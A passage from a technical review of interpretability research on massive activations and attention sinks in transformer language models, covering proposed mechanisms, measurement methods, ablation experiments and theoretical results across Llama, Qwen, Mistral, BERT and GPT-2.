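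Their explanation starts from the fact that the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head, whatever its query and key. With the weights fixed, the attention block reduces to a single matrix multiplication:

$$F_{\text{attn}}(x_1) = \Big(\sum_{h} W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\Big)\, x_1$$

Here $x_1$ is the first token's normalised vector, $W_V^{(h)}$ turns it into the value vector of head $h$, and $W_O^{(h)}$ maps that value back into the residual stream. The first token of every text goes through the same matrix, whereas the output at later positions is a mixture of several tokens' values that changes with the context. According to Sun and colleagues (2026), this fixed matrix turns the first token's vector towards a direction that strongly activates the feed-forward block that writes the massive activations.

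This explains why the model treats a given first token identically in every text, but it does not fully explain why 31,887 different tokens all end up near one direction. A fixed matrix generally sends different inputs to different outputs. The outputs would point in nearly the same direction if the embeddings shared a component that the matrix enlarges. The exceptions fit this idea. Most are rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their embeddings have barely moved from their random starting values, so they may lack the shared component.

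*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that Mistral-7B has no massive activations at the first token of a text if that token is an ordinary one. They appear at the first full stop instead. If the text begins with the special start-of-text token, they appear at that token and not at the full stop. Sun and colleagues (2024) had listed Mistral-7B among the models with massive activations at the first token, so the result may depend on the text or on the version of the model.

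Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that full stops and newlines become isolated much as the first token is. A delimiter's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the vector of learned RMSNorm weights, so normalisation makes it unusually long. In many early-layer heads, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself. A head that puts a weight of 0.95 on the token itself outputs little besides that token's value, as it would at the first position. The same matrices that act on the first token then turn the delimiter's vector towards the same direction.

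In Mistral-7B, adding a token at the start of the text stopped the full stop from spiking. This suggests that whether a delimiter attends to itself depends on what precedes it, contrary to this account. The account also doesn't explain why only the first full stop spikes in Llama 2 7B, when later ones have the same embedding.

Sun and colleagues (2024) suggest that these tokens are suitable places for a model to store a constant because every later token can attend to the first one, and a full stop has little meaning to lose when huge values dominate its vector. They also suggest that the values appear only after a layer or more because attention must first pass the token's meaning on to other tokens. These are conjectures about what training favours, and the interventions do not test them.

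### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

The remaining step is how one block turns an ordinary vector into one with an entry of 2,500. Sun and colleagues (2026) derive this from the formula for the Llama feed-forward block. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $D_{ki}$ an entry of $W_{\text{down}}$. The output in dimension $k$ is then:

$$F(x)_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,\text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

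At spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, SiLU leaves the direction and length of its input largely unchanged, as they found on 1,024 sentences. Replacing $\text{SiLU}(z)$ with $z$ leaves a product of two terms that are both linear in $x$:

$$F(x)_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x) = x^\top U_k\, x, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

Only the symmetric part of $U_k$, which is $S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(U_k + U_k^\top)$, affects the result. A symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with its own gain, the eigenvalue. In the dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If $s$ is the matching eigenvector, with length 1, and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $x$, the output simplifies to:

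$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

The last step holds because RMSNorm gives every vector a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, once its learned weights are folded into the next matrix. The paper prints the final expression as $\lambda_k \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which must be a misprint, because the line before it contains the square, which equals $d\cos^2\theta$ under the paper's definition of RMSNorm.

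The formula shows that few tokens spike because a token has to lie quite close to the trigger direction $s$ before the block's output becomes extreme. For a vector pointing in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions, $\cos^2\theta$ averages 1/4,096, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. A cosine of 0.1 to $s$ gives about 41 times $\lambda_k$, and a cosine of 0.5 gives 1,024 times $\lambda_k$.

The affected dimensions spike together because their matrices $S_k$ have nearly the same leading eigenvector. An input in that direction triggers them all, and the ratio between their values depends only on the eigenvalues. The figures from 2024 are consistent with a fixed ratio. If the two largest values in Llama 2 7B belong to the first token and the next two to the delimiter, the ratios are 1.69 (2,622 to 1,547) and 1.68 (802 to 477).

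The large eigenvalues come from a few unusually large weights $D_{ki}$ for which the rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in almost the same direction. The factors $(g_i \cdot x)$ and $(u_i \cdot x)$ then grow together, so their product behaves like a square. Sun and colleagues (2026) found matrices with eigenvalues this large only in the blocks that write or cancel massive activations. They note the match with earlier work by Yu and colleagues on "super weights".

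The squaring is not essential, however. The same team trained 7-billion-parameter models with other kinds of block and recorded the largest activation in each:

| Block | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama feed-forward block | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Older two-layer block with GELU, a curve similar to SiLU | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Single linear layer | 688 | 12.5 |
| Extra attention blocks in place of feed-forward blocks | 637 | 10.8 |

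The GELU block does not multiply two projections of its input, but its massive activations are nearly as large and also arise in a single step. With a linear layer, which cannot square its input, they build up gradually over many layers. The quadratic formula therefore describes how Llama-style models produce massive activations, but a model can develop them without that mechanism.

### A single trigger dimension

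Mao and colleagues dispute the step that replaces SiLU with its input, and argue that one entry of the feed-forward block's input is enough to trigger the massive activations. For their main example, they gave Llama 3.2 1B, which has 2,048 dimensions, sequences of five random tokens and examined the normalised vectors entering layer 2's feed-forward block. In one sequence, dimension 894 was 8.8 at the first token, where every other entry was below 2 in magnitude. At the four later tokens, dimension 894 ranged from −0.8 to 1.0.

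To test whether this entry causes the massive activations, they fed the block random vectors drawn from a distribution that occasionally produces very large values. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest value into dimension 894, but not when they moved it into dimension 0 or 1742. With distributions that produced larger extremes, the largest output rose from about 40 to about 400.

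They derive the effect by letting one entry, $x_i$, grow while the others stay fixed. Each gate value $g_j \cdot x$ is then roughly $g_{ji}x_i$. For a large positive $x_i$, SiLU passes it on almost unchanged if $g_{ji}$ is positive and reduces it to almost nothing if $g_{ji}$ is negative. The second factor is roughly $u_{ji}x_i$, so the block's output approaches

$$F(x) \approx x_i^2 \sum_{j:\,g_{ji}>0} g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,D_j$$

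where $D_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$. For dimension 894, a single column, number 1417, accounts for nearly the whole sum. Most of that column's own size lies in the dimensions where massive activations appear. The block's output is therefore roughly a fixed column multiplied by the square of one input entry.

Mao and colleagues identified a trigger dimension in six models. They also compared the gate values at the first token before and after SiLU, using the cosine and the ratio of lengths, which would both be 1 if SiLU changed nothing. The sign in the table shows whether the trigger works at large positive or large negative values.

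| Model | Layer | Trigger dimension | Sign | Cosine | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 310 | + | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | + | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 894 | + | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 | 2 | − | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | − | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 1395 | − | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They judge that only Llama 2 7B comes close enough to 1. The second model in the table is nearly as close, so the count of one in six depends on the threshold. But the two Qwen models clearly fail, so the approximation cannot be a general explanation.

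The output can still grow with the square of the input when the cosine is low. A low cosine means that SiLU suppresses much of the gate vector, mostly its negative entries, but the formula from Mao and colleagues shows that the few remaining positive entries can still produce quadratic growth.

Their evidence for a single trigger is weaker in real text than with random vectors. In ten natural sentences, they overwrote dimension 894 at the first token with a range of values. They found massive activations at +25 and none at −25, but they also report that these activations, and the first token's usual share of attention, persisted at any value above about −2.5. This includes zero, where a trigger that needs a large positive value should be off. A large value in dimension 894 is therefore enough to produce massive activations, but the other 2,047 entries of a real first token seem able to produce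 them without it.

### Normalisation weights and massive weights

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the learned weights of RMSNorm a larger role. The paper studies Qwen3-4B, where massive activations first appear at layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's normalised vector is about as long as those of other tokens. At layer 7, the first token's normalised vector is much longer when it enters the feed-forward block.

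Since RMSNorm gives every vector the same length before applying its learned weights, the difference must come from those weights. For example, the vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2. Learned weights of 4, 1, 1 and 1 turn them into (8, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1, 1), whose lengths are 8 and about 4.4. Shi and colleagues found that at layer 7, the first token's vector is concentrated in dimensions with large learned weights much more than other tokens' vectors are. The feed-forward block then amplifies the difference. They conclude that the feed-forward block is the main source of massive activations and that the preceding RMSNorm regulates their size.

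This differs from the quadratic account mainly in where the effect of the RMSNorm weights is counted. Sun and colleagues (2026) fold those weights into the matrices that follow, so the eigenvalues already include any effect the weights have. Mao and colleagues measure their trigger after the weights have been applied, so a large weight may be part of the reason dimension 894 reaches 8.8.

Massive values are already present in the block's intermediate vector, the product of the two projections before $W_{\text{down}}$ brings it back to the size of the residual stream. Oh and colleagues fed the model its start-of-text token, took the five largest entries of this vector and called the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that produce them "massive weights". In Llama 3 8B, these ten rows contain 40,960 numbers, about 0.0005 per cent of the model's parameters.

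They then tried two opposite changes, zeroing only these rows or zeroing everything else in the two matrices. The table shows perplexity averaged over three bodies of text:

| Model | Layer | Unmodified | Massive weights zeroed | All other rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 of 32 | 8.2 | 122.7 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 of 80 | 5.4 | 7,707 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 of 126 | 3.6 | 1,135 | 5.8 |

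Keeping only the massive weights is far less harmful than removing them. Oh and colleagues infer that pretraining concentrates on these weights, but the interventions on activations suggest a narrower explanation. Zeroing the massive weights stops the block from writing the massive activations, and that alone is enough to ruin a Llama model. The layer's other rows have a more ordinary role, and later layers may be able to compensate for some of what is lost when they are removed. When Oh and colleagues zeroed the top 50 massive weights in Mixtral, its performance dropped considerably but did not collapse.

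### One direction or one dimension

In all four accounts, massive activations originate in an early feed-forward block, where a few weights with unusual values respond to a particular kind of input. Sun and colleagues (2026) describe that input as a direction, which may involve many dimensions, while Mao and colleagues describe it as a single dimension. The two descriptions would coincide if the direction had most of its length in that dimension. Llama 2 7B is the natural model to check, since the quadratic approximation works best there. If the descriptions do coincide, the shared eigenvector should have its largest entry at dimension 310.

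In Llama 3.2 1B, massive activations appear when the trigger dimension is +25 but not when it is −25. Under the pure quadratic form, both signs should work equally well, because $x$ and $-x$ give the same output. SiLU accounts for the difference, since reversing the sign closes the gates that were open and opens others, which lead to different columns of $W_{\text{down}}$. The approximation was only meant for vectors that already lead to massive activations, so this result does not refute it where it was derived, but it does show that SiLU helps determine which vectors those are.

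The broader direction works better in real text because it lets the other entries make up for a trigger dimension set to zero. Mao and colleagues note that in some models the effect is spread over several dimensions or columns. They leave open why training turns one particular dimension into the trigger.

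## Attention sinks and the reasons proposed for them

In most Llama models, the first token of a text carries massive activations and is also an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention from many later tokens regardless of its meaning. Full stops and other separators can be sinks too. Su and colleagues describe such tokens as uninformative, so it is puzzling that a model trained only to predict text attends to them so heavily.

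### Measuring a sink

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced a measure that later work has adopted. For head $h$ in layer $l$, they average the attention that token $k$ receives from itself and from every later token in a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}^{l,h}$$

Here $A_{i,k}^{l,h}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $k$. This average is the sink score of token $k$ in that head. The sink ratio is the share of heads whose sink score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, in a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads:

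$$\text{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\big(\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\big)$$

They set the threshold $\epsilon$ to 0.3 and the text length $T$ to 64 tokens, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. The length has to stay the same across comparisons because early tokens have few others to attend to, which raises the first token's score in short texts. If a head spread its attention evenly, the first token's score would be about 0.07 in a text of 64 tokens but 0.34 in a text of eight, which is above the threshold even though there is no sink.

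The table shows the sink ratio of the first token for ordinary text, for random tokens, and for one token repeated 64 times.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Sinks still appear when the text is meaningless, so they do not depend on what the first token means. In three of the models, they disappear when the input is one token repeated, because those models use position only when they compare queries with keys. Every weighted average of the tokens' values is then the same, so the tokens end up with identical vectors. All of them have massive activations, and the attention spreads across them. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding, so its repeated tokens still have different vectors.

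The ratio of 99 per cent reflects a low threshold, because a head's average weight only has to exceed 0.3 for it to count as a sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used a threshold of 0.8 and found that 46 per cent of heads in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B exceeded it.

### From BERT's separator to the first token

Researchers noticed this pattern years before it was called an attention sink. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found heads in BERT that attend to delimiters, including the separator token that BERT's input format requires. They also found heads with recognisable grammatical functions, such as linking verbs to their direct objects. They suggested that when such a head's function does not apply to a token, such as one without an object, attending to a delimiter serves as a no-op that adds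 almost nothing. In the same year, Jesse Vig and Yonatan Belinkov described similar behaviour as "null attention".

Whether a head adds anything depends on the value vectors as well as the weights. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures a token's contribution by the length of its transformed value vector multiplied by its attention weight, $\|\alpha f(x)\|$. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. One with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, although an attention map would show it as nearly irrelevant.

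Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after running into the phenomenon while trying to save memory. A model that generates text caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache keeps growing as the text gets longer, and the obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. When Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, using a cache of 1,024 tokens, perplexity reached 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

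The damage was less severe in some other models. The next table gives perplexity on a longer test, with a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 7B and 2,048 for the rest.

| Model | No first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,360 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to the softmax denominator, which shrinks when the first token is dropped. If that token holds 0.9 of a head's attention, dropping it multiplies every other weight by ten. A head that was adding very little then adds a large mixture of recent tokens, and this can happen in most heads at once.

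One proposed explanation is that attention sinks form because the attention weights must sum to one, and that they usually form at the first few tokens because nearly all later tokens can attend to those.

### The no-op argument

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, turned this idea into an explanation of outliers as well as sinks. Their argument runs as follows:

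1. At some tokens, the best thing a head can do for the prediction is to leave the residual stream unchanged.
2. Its attention weights must sum to one, so it cannot produce a zero output by giving every token a weight of zero.
3. It can come close by putting nearly all its weight on a common token with little information, whose value vector training can shrink towards zero.
4. The other tokens must then have weights near zero, which requires a wide gap between the sink's attention score and theirs. Exact zeros would require an infinite gap.
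5. Normalisation scales large values down before attention uses them. The preceding feed-forward block must therefore produce extreme values to leave a wide enough gap.
6. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so it always passes back some gradient. Training therefore keeps widening the gap, and the outliers keep growing.

How wide the gap must be follows from the softmax formula. Suppose one sink token scores $g$ higher than each of $n$ other tokens, which all score the same. The others together receive

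$$\frac{n}{e^{g}+n}$$

of the attention. With 1,000 other tokens, reducing their share to 1 per cent takes a gap of 11.5, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes 13.8. Each further tenfold reduction costs another 2.3.

The evidence for the early steps comes from BERT-base, which Bondarenko and colleagues fine-tuned on the MNLI task. They recorded the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in layers 10 and 11 and counted any value more than six standard deviations from the mean as an outlier. The outliers occurred in only a few dimensions, and more than 97 per cent of them fell on delimiters (the separator token, full stops and commas).

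"Quantizable Transformers: Removing Outliers by Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing" examines head 3 in BERT because dimension 180, which had the most outliers, falls in the third block of 64 features, the block that head outputs. The match is loose, since every BERT head computes its queries, keys and values from all 768 dimensions. The head's behaviour still fits the paper's argument that outliers arise when heads learn to leave the residual stream nearly unchanged. It often put almost all its attention on delimiters with small value vectors, so it added little to the stream. In other cases it kept some attention on ordinary tokens and updated the stream selectively.

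A small vision transformer showed a similar pattern at uninformative image patches, often in the background, but the value vectors of these patches were not as close to zero.

The outliers that Bondarenko and colleagues found in BERT fall almost entirely on delimiters. This makes them more like massive activations than like the outlier dimensions that Kovaleva and colleagues found in BERT, though the two groups used different criteria and identified different dimensions. Bondarenko and colleagues' BERT analysis is observational and shows that outliers and no-ops occur together. They tested separately whether the no-ops cause the outliers, by training models whose softmax can output exact zeros.

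The last premise, that gradients keep widening the gap and enlarging the outliers, is the weakest, because a gradient can become negligible without reaching zero. The derivative of a softmax weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.0099 at a weight of 0.99 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) proved for a simplified model that the sink's score grows only as $\tfrac{1}{2}\log t$, where $t$ is training time, which adds about 3.5 between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000.

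Normalisation also weakens the link from the gap to the outliers, because once an entry dominates its vector, further growth can widen the gap only slightly. When Guo and colleagues replaced the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent in small models trained on an artificial task, the sinks remained but the very large residual-stream vectors disappeared. In OLMo-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the length of the first token's vector did keep growing as predicted, roughly linearly during training, but softmax alone does not explain that growth.

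### A key that absorbs attention

Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's residual vector is very long, but its keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key attracts attention because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries. Because its value vector is short, the token behaves like a constant added to the attention scores, and Gu and colleagues call it a key bias.

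If this is right, a model with an explicit key bias should not need a sink at a real token. A test of this used Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings, trained on 5 billion tokens of text. In some of the models, each head had a learned key, a learned value or both, which belonged to no token in the text.

| Addition | Sink ratio of the addition | Sink ratio of the first real token | Validation loss |
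|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned token before the text | 74.1% | 0% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

Every variant with an extra key moved the sink away from the text. The key's value could be exactly zero without raising the loss, so these models need no information from the sink. The ratio rose from 18 to more than 70 per cent, which suggests that many heads can use a no-op and that the first token is a poor one.

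Gu and colleagues then fixed the added value vector at something other than zero, pointing it along one axis. The ratio for the added key was 70.0 per cent when the vector had a length of 1, 44.4 per cent at a length of 5 and 1.5 per cent at a length of 20, where the first real token's ratio rose to 25.9 per cent. The loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72. Attention therefore moves back to a real token when the added key contributes something the model would have to cancel, which is the best direct support for the third step of the no-op argument.

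They also tested the requirement that weights sum to one. A model that passed each score through a sigmoid, which gives every token its own weight between 0 and 1, had a sink ratio of 0.4 per cent. With the same sigmoid weights rescaled to sum to one, the ratio was 30.2 per cent. The two models had losses of 3.70 and 3.74. At a billion parameters, replacing softmax with the unnormalised sigmoid reduced the ratio from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent, though the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. (Without normalisation the weights have no fixed total, so the researchers rescaled them only for the purpose of measurement.)

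The sink does not have to form at the first position. Replacing the first two tokens of every training text with random ones moved the sink mainly to the second token. Putting the same token in the second or third position of every text made the sink form there. A constant token seems to be a better place for a key bias than the first token, provided that most other tokens can attend to it.

### Heads that are dormant on some inputs

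Guo and colleagues propose that many heads are active on some inputs and dormant on others, and that a sink marks the dormant state. On this account, a head that does nothing on one input can still be useful on others.

They developed the idea on an artificial task with an alphabet of 64 characters. After most characters, the next one is sampled according to how often each character follows the current one in Shakespeare. After three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is instead a copy of the one before the trigger. In a trained transformer with one layer and one head, the feed-forward block handled the ordinary characters and the attention head did the copying. At the ordinary characters, the head attended to the start-of-text token, whose value vector was the shortest. Removing the head's output ruined the copying but didn't affect the other predictions.

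They found a similar division between types of text in head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B, counting from zero. This head attends to varied tokens in GitHub code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero greatly increased the loss on code and had minimal effect on Wikipedia. They picked this head because its behaviour is easy to interpret. Many other heads also change with the context, but by less obvious rules, so the experiment does not establish how many sinks can be explained this way.

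Guo and colleagues also explain how the sink develops during training, through a process they call mutual reinforcement. If the start token already has a short value vector, moving attention to it reduces the unwanted output at ordinary characters, so training raises the token's attention score. As the token receives more attention, its remaining value vector interferes more with predictions, so training shrinks that vector too. In OLMo-7B, attention to the first token and the full stop in layer 24 rose to more than 0.9 early in training, and their value vectors then shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as the account predicts.

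### Protection against over-mixing

Each attention block mixes information between tokens, and repeated mixing makes their vectors more alike. Over many layers or a long text, the differences a model needs for prediction can disappear. Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks slow this down by keeping many heads nearly inactive.

They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input affects token $j$ after $L$ layers, and derive an upper limit:

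$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

$C$ bounds how much any layer can amplify a change. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the sum of all heads' attention weights between two tokens, plus a term for a token's own residual stream. The formula multiplies these along every route from $i$ to $j$ and adds the results. With one head and a sink that takes 0.9 of the attention, a route that passes between ordinary tokens twice has a weight of at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. This upper bound leaves out the effect of a change on the attention weights themselves, and lowering it does not guarantee that the actual effect falls.

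The main experiment changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how much each token's vector changed. The effect spread little when the start-of-text token was present, but when that token was removed, attention became much more even and the effect spread widely.

The group's own training runs offer another possible explanation for this result. They trained models of about 120 million parameters with the start token always in first position. Removing that token after training reduced the sink ratio from 90.8 to 0.05 per cent and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed start token had a sink ratio of 65 per cent at whatever token came first, and a loss of 2.70. Removing a start token that a model has always had therefore breaks the model, and the wide spread in Gemma may result from that failure. It does not show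 how much mixing a model would do if it had learned to work without sinks.

The account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads above the 0.8 threshold rises from 46 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 73 per cent at 70 billion and 78 per cent at 405 billion. Small models trained on longer texts also had more sinks. But Gu and colleagues, using the 0.3 threshold, found a clear increase with size only in Pythia, one of five model families. Llama 2 was already above 90 per cent at 7 billion parameters, so its share could not rise much. The trend in Llama 3.1 also fits the dormant-head account if larger models have more specialised heads, which would be inactive more often.

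Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise performs a no-op by attending to the start token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so attending to the start token adds the least to the head's output.

### A proof for one kind of task

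These experiments show that models use sinks, but not that sinks are necessary. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that they are necessary for one task. The input is a start token followed by tokens with random content, one of which is a trigger. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

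The theorem for a single layer of softmax attention states that, for any positive $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, if the worst error is small enough, every token other than the trigger gives the start token a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof is by contradiction. If a noticeable share of the attention fell on an ordinary token where the output should be zero, the value matrix would have to map that token close to zero. It cannot, because the same matrix has to preserve the token's content for the average at the trigger. Only the start token's value can be zero everywhere without losing content.

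With several layers, the theorem guarantees only a sink in at least one layer, at one or more positions. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights sum to one. A layer that uses it instead of softmax can solve the task exactly with no attention on the start token. Ran-Milo confirmed both results by training small models on sequences of 16 tokens. In a four-layer softmax model with four heads per layer, some heads had sinks and others did not.

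Guo and colleagues appear to contradict this, because their simplified model can reach its lowest loss without a strong sink. The start token's value then exactly cancels the unwanted contribution of the other tokens. This works because they assume that each character occurs equally often in every text, so the contribution is always the same. Real text is closer to Ran-Milo's task, where the content is random and no fixed value can cancel its contribution.

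The proof supports the first half of the no-op argument, which concludes that nearly all the attention must go to one token. It does not show that outliers must grow, because a weight of 0.99 or 0.999 requires only a moderate gap between attention scores before the softmax. The proof also covers only attention layers. In a full transformer, a feed-forward block or another head could remove some of the unwanted output, and a head needs to be harmless only on typical text. Ran-Milo does not claim that every architecture needs sinks, and notes that they do not appear in gated attention, where a model can switch off a head's output directly.

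### Which accounts exclude one another

The no-op, key-bias and dormant-head explanations are compatible because they describe different aspects of the same behaviour. A dormant head is one that performs a no-op on the current input, which it does through a key bias at the sink token. Guo and colleagues' account mainly adds to the no-op hypothesis by explaining when the no-op occurs and how training produces it, although they present it as an alternative.

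Avoiding over-mixing can be another reason why a head lowers the loss by doing nothing. It cannot be the only reason, because Ran-Milo's single-layer models develop strong sinks on sequences of 16 tokens, and these models are too shallow and the sequences too short for the collapse that Barbero and colleagues describe. In deep models the two reasons are hard to separate, because a head with nothing useful to add would also mix tokens needlessly if it had no sink.

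*What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) gives a geometric account in which a sink is a reference point, a fixed location in the space of vectors that lets the model relate all other tokens to one another in a common coordinate system. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, a key with a zero value replaced the sink without hurting performance, so tokens do not need to receive any content from the reference point. A fixed key could still provide a common standard for attention scores, and in that form the geometric account is compatible with a key bias.

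Explanations of the sink conflict over whether it adds a useful constant to a given head's output or adds nothing. Sun and colleagues (2024) hold that attention to tokens with massive activations adds an implicit bias to the attention output, roughly the same vector for every token that attends to them. In the small models of Gu and colleagues, a learned value gave the same loss as a value of zero, which supports the view that the sink adds nothing. This does not settle the question for large models, where some heads could add a constant and others nothing.

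Even if researchers agreed on what sinks are for, they would still have to explain how models build them. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to a circuit that involves learned query biases and position embeddings. They point out that other models have sinks but lack one or another of the circuit's components, and conclude that no single mechanism produces sinks in all transformers. A change that disables the circuit in GPT-2 may therefore have no effect on sinks in Llama, which has no learned position embeddings.

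## Whether massive activations and attention sinks need each other

The first token of a text is usually both a spike token and an attention sink. Sun and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models use massive activations to draw attention to certain tokens. The order of events across layers fits this conclusion, at least in GPT-2. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that massive activations first appear there in layer 2, and that attention concentrates on the start-of-text token from layer 3 on. Later experiments found that much of the sink does depend on the massive activations in an ordinary trained model, but that models trained from scratch with a different normalisation have strong sinks and much smaller activations. There is weaker evidence that large activations can occur with few sinks.

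### From a spike to a constant key

In a pre-norm model, an attention block receives a normalised copy of each token's vector. Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that this normalisation links the two phenomena. The measurements from Llama 2 7B can illustrate their argument. Suppose that the two largest values belong to the first token and the next two to the first full stop, and that every other entry is 0.2. Ignoring signs and learned weights, RMSNorm then has this effect:

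| Token | Extreme entries before | Extreme entries after | Other entries after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2,622 and 1,547 | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0.004 |
| First full stop | 802 and 477 | 55.0 and 32.7 | 0.014 |

The full stop's extreme values are less than a third of the first token's, but the two vectors are almost identical after normalisation. The other 4,094 entries, which distinguished the two tokens, are now close to zero.

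A head computes a token's key by multiplying this vector by its matrix $W_K$. With only two entries of any size, the key of a spike token $s$ is approximately

$$k_s \approx 55\,w_a + 33\,w_b$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the columns of $W_K$ that multiply the two extreme entries. Those columns are fixed after training, so a head computes nearly the same key for every spike token in every text. Sun and colleagues found that these keys usually occupy only one or two of a head's 128 dimensions. The input also stays much the same from layer to layer, since Shi and colleagues found that the direction of the vector is stable once massive activations have formed.

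Heads can therefore learn queries that match the spike token's constant key. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spike token gets the highest attention score almost regardless of the text. In other heads, the queries are no closer to this key than to the others, and attention depends on the content of the text.

The evidence for this last step is weaker. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with a two-dimensional t-SNE map of one head of each kind, and t-SNE does not preserve distances faithfully. However, the step is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that the sink's key is short but points in nearly the same direction as most queries. The derivation also leaves out Llama's rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so even a constant key gets a score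 that varies somewhat with distance.

Once one entry dominates a vector, further growth in that entry barely changes the normalised vector or the key computed from it. This helps to explain why massive activations and attention sinks can change in opposite directions. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training data of their own 7-billion-parameter model, the sink ratio rose from 46.0 to 63.3 per cent, while the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848.

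### Switching off the spike in a trained model

Mao and colleagues directly tested the link between massive activations and attention sinks. They varied the first token's trigger dimension in ten sentences given to Llama 3.2 1B and measured the average share of attention that this token received in the next layer.

Without intervention, the first token receives 0.89 of the attention. The share stays near that level until the trigger dimension falls below about −2.5. At −7.5 and below, the share is about 0.46, and the massive activations disappear. The standard deviation across the ten sentences is below 0.03.

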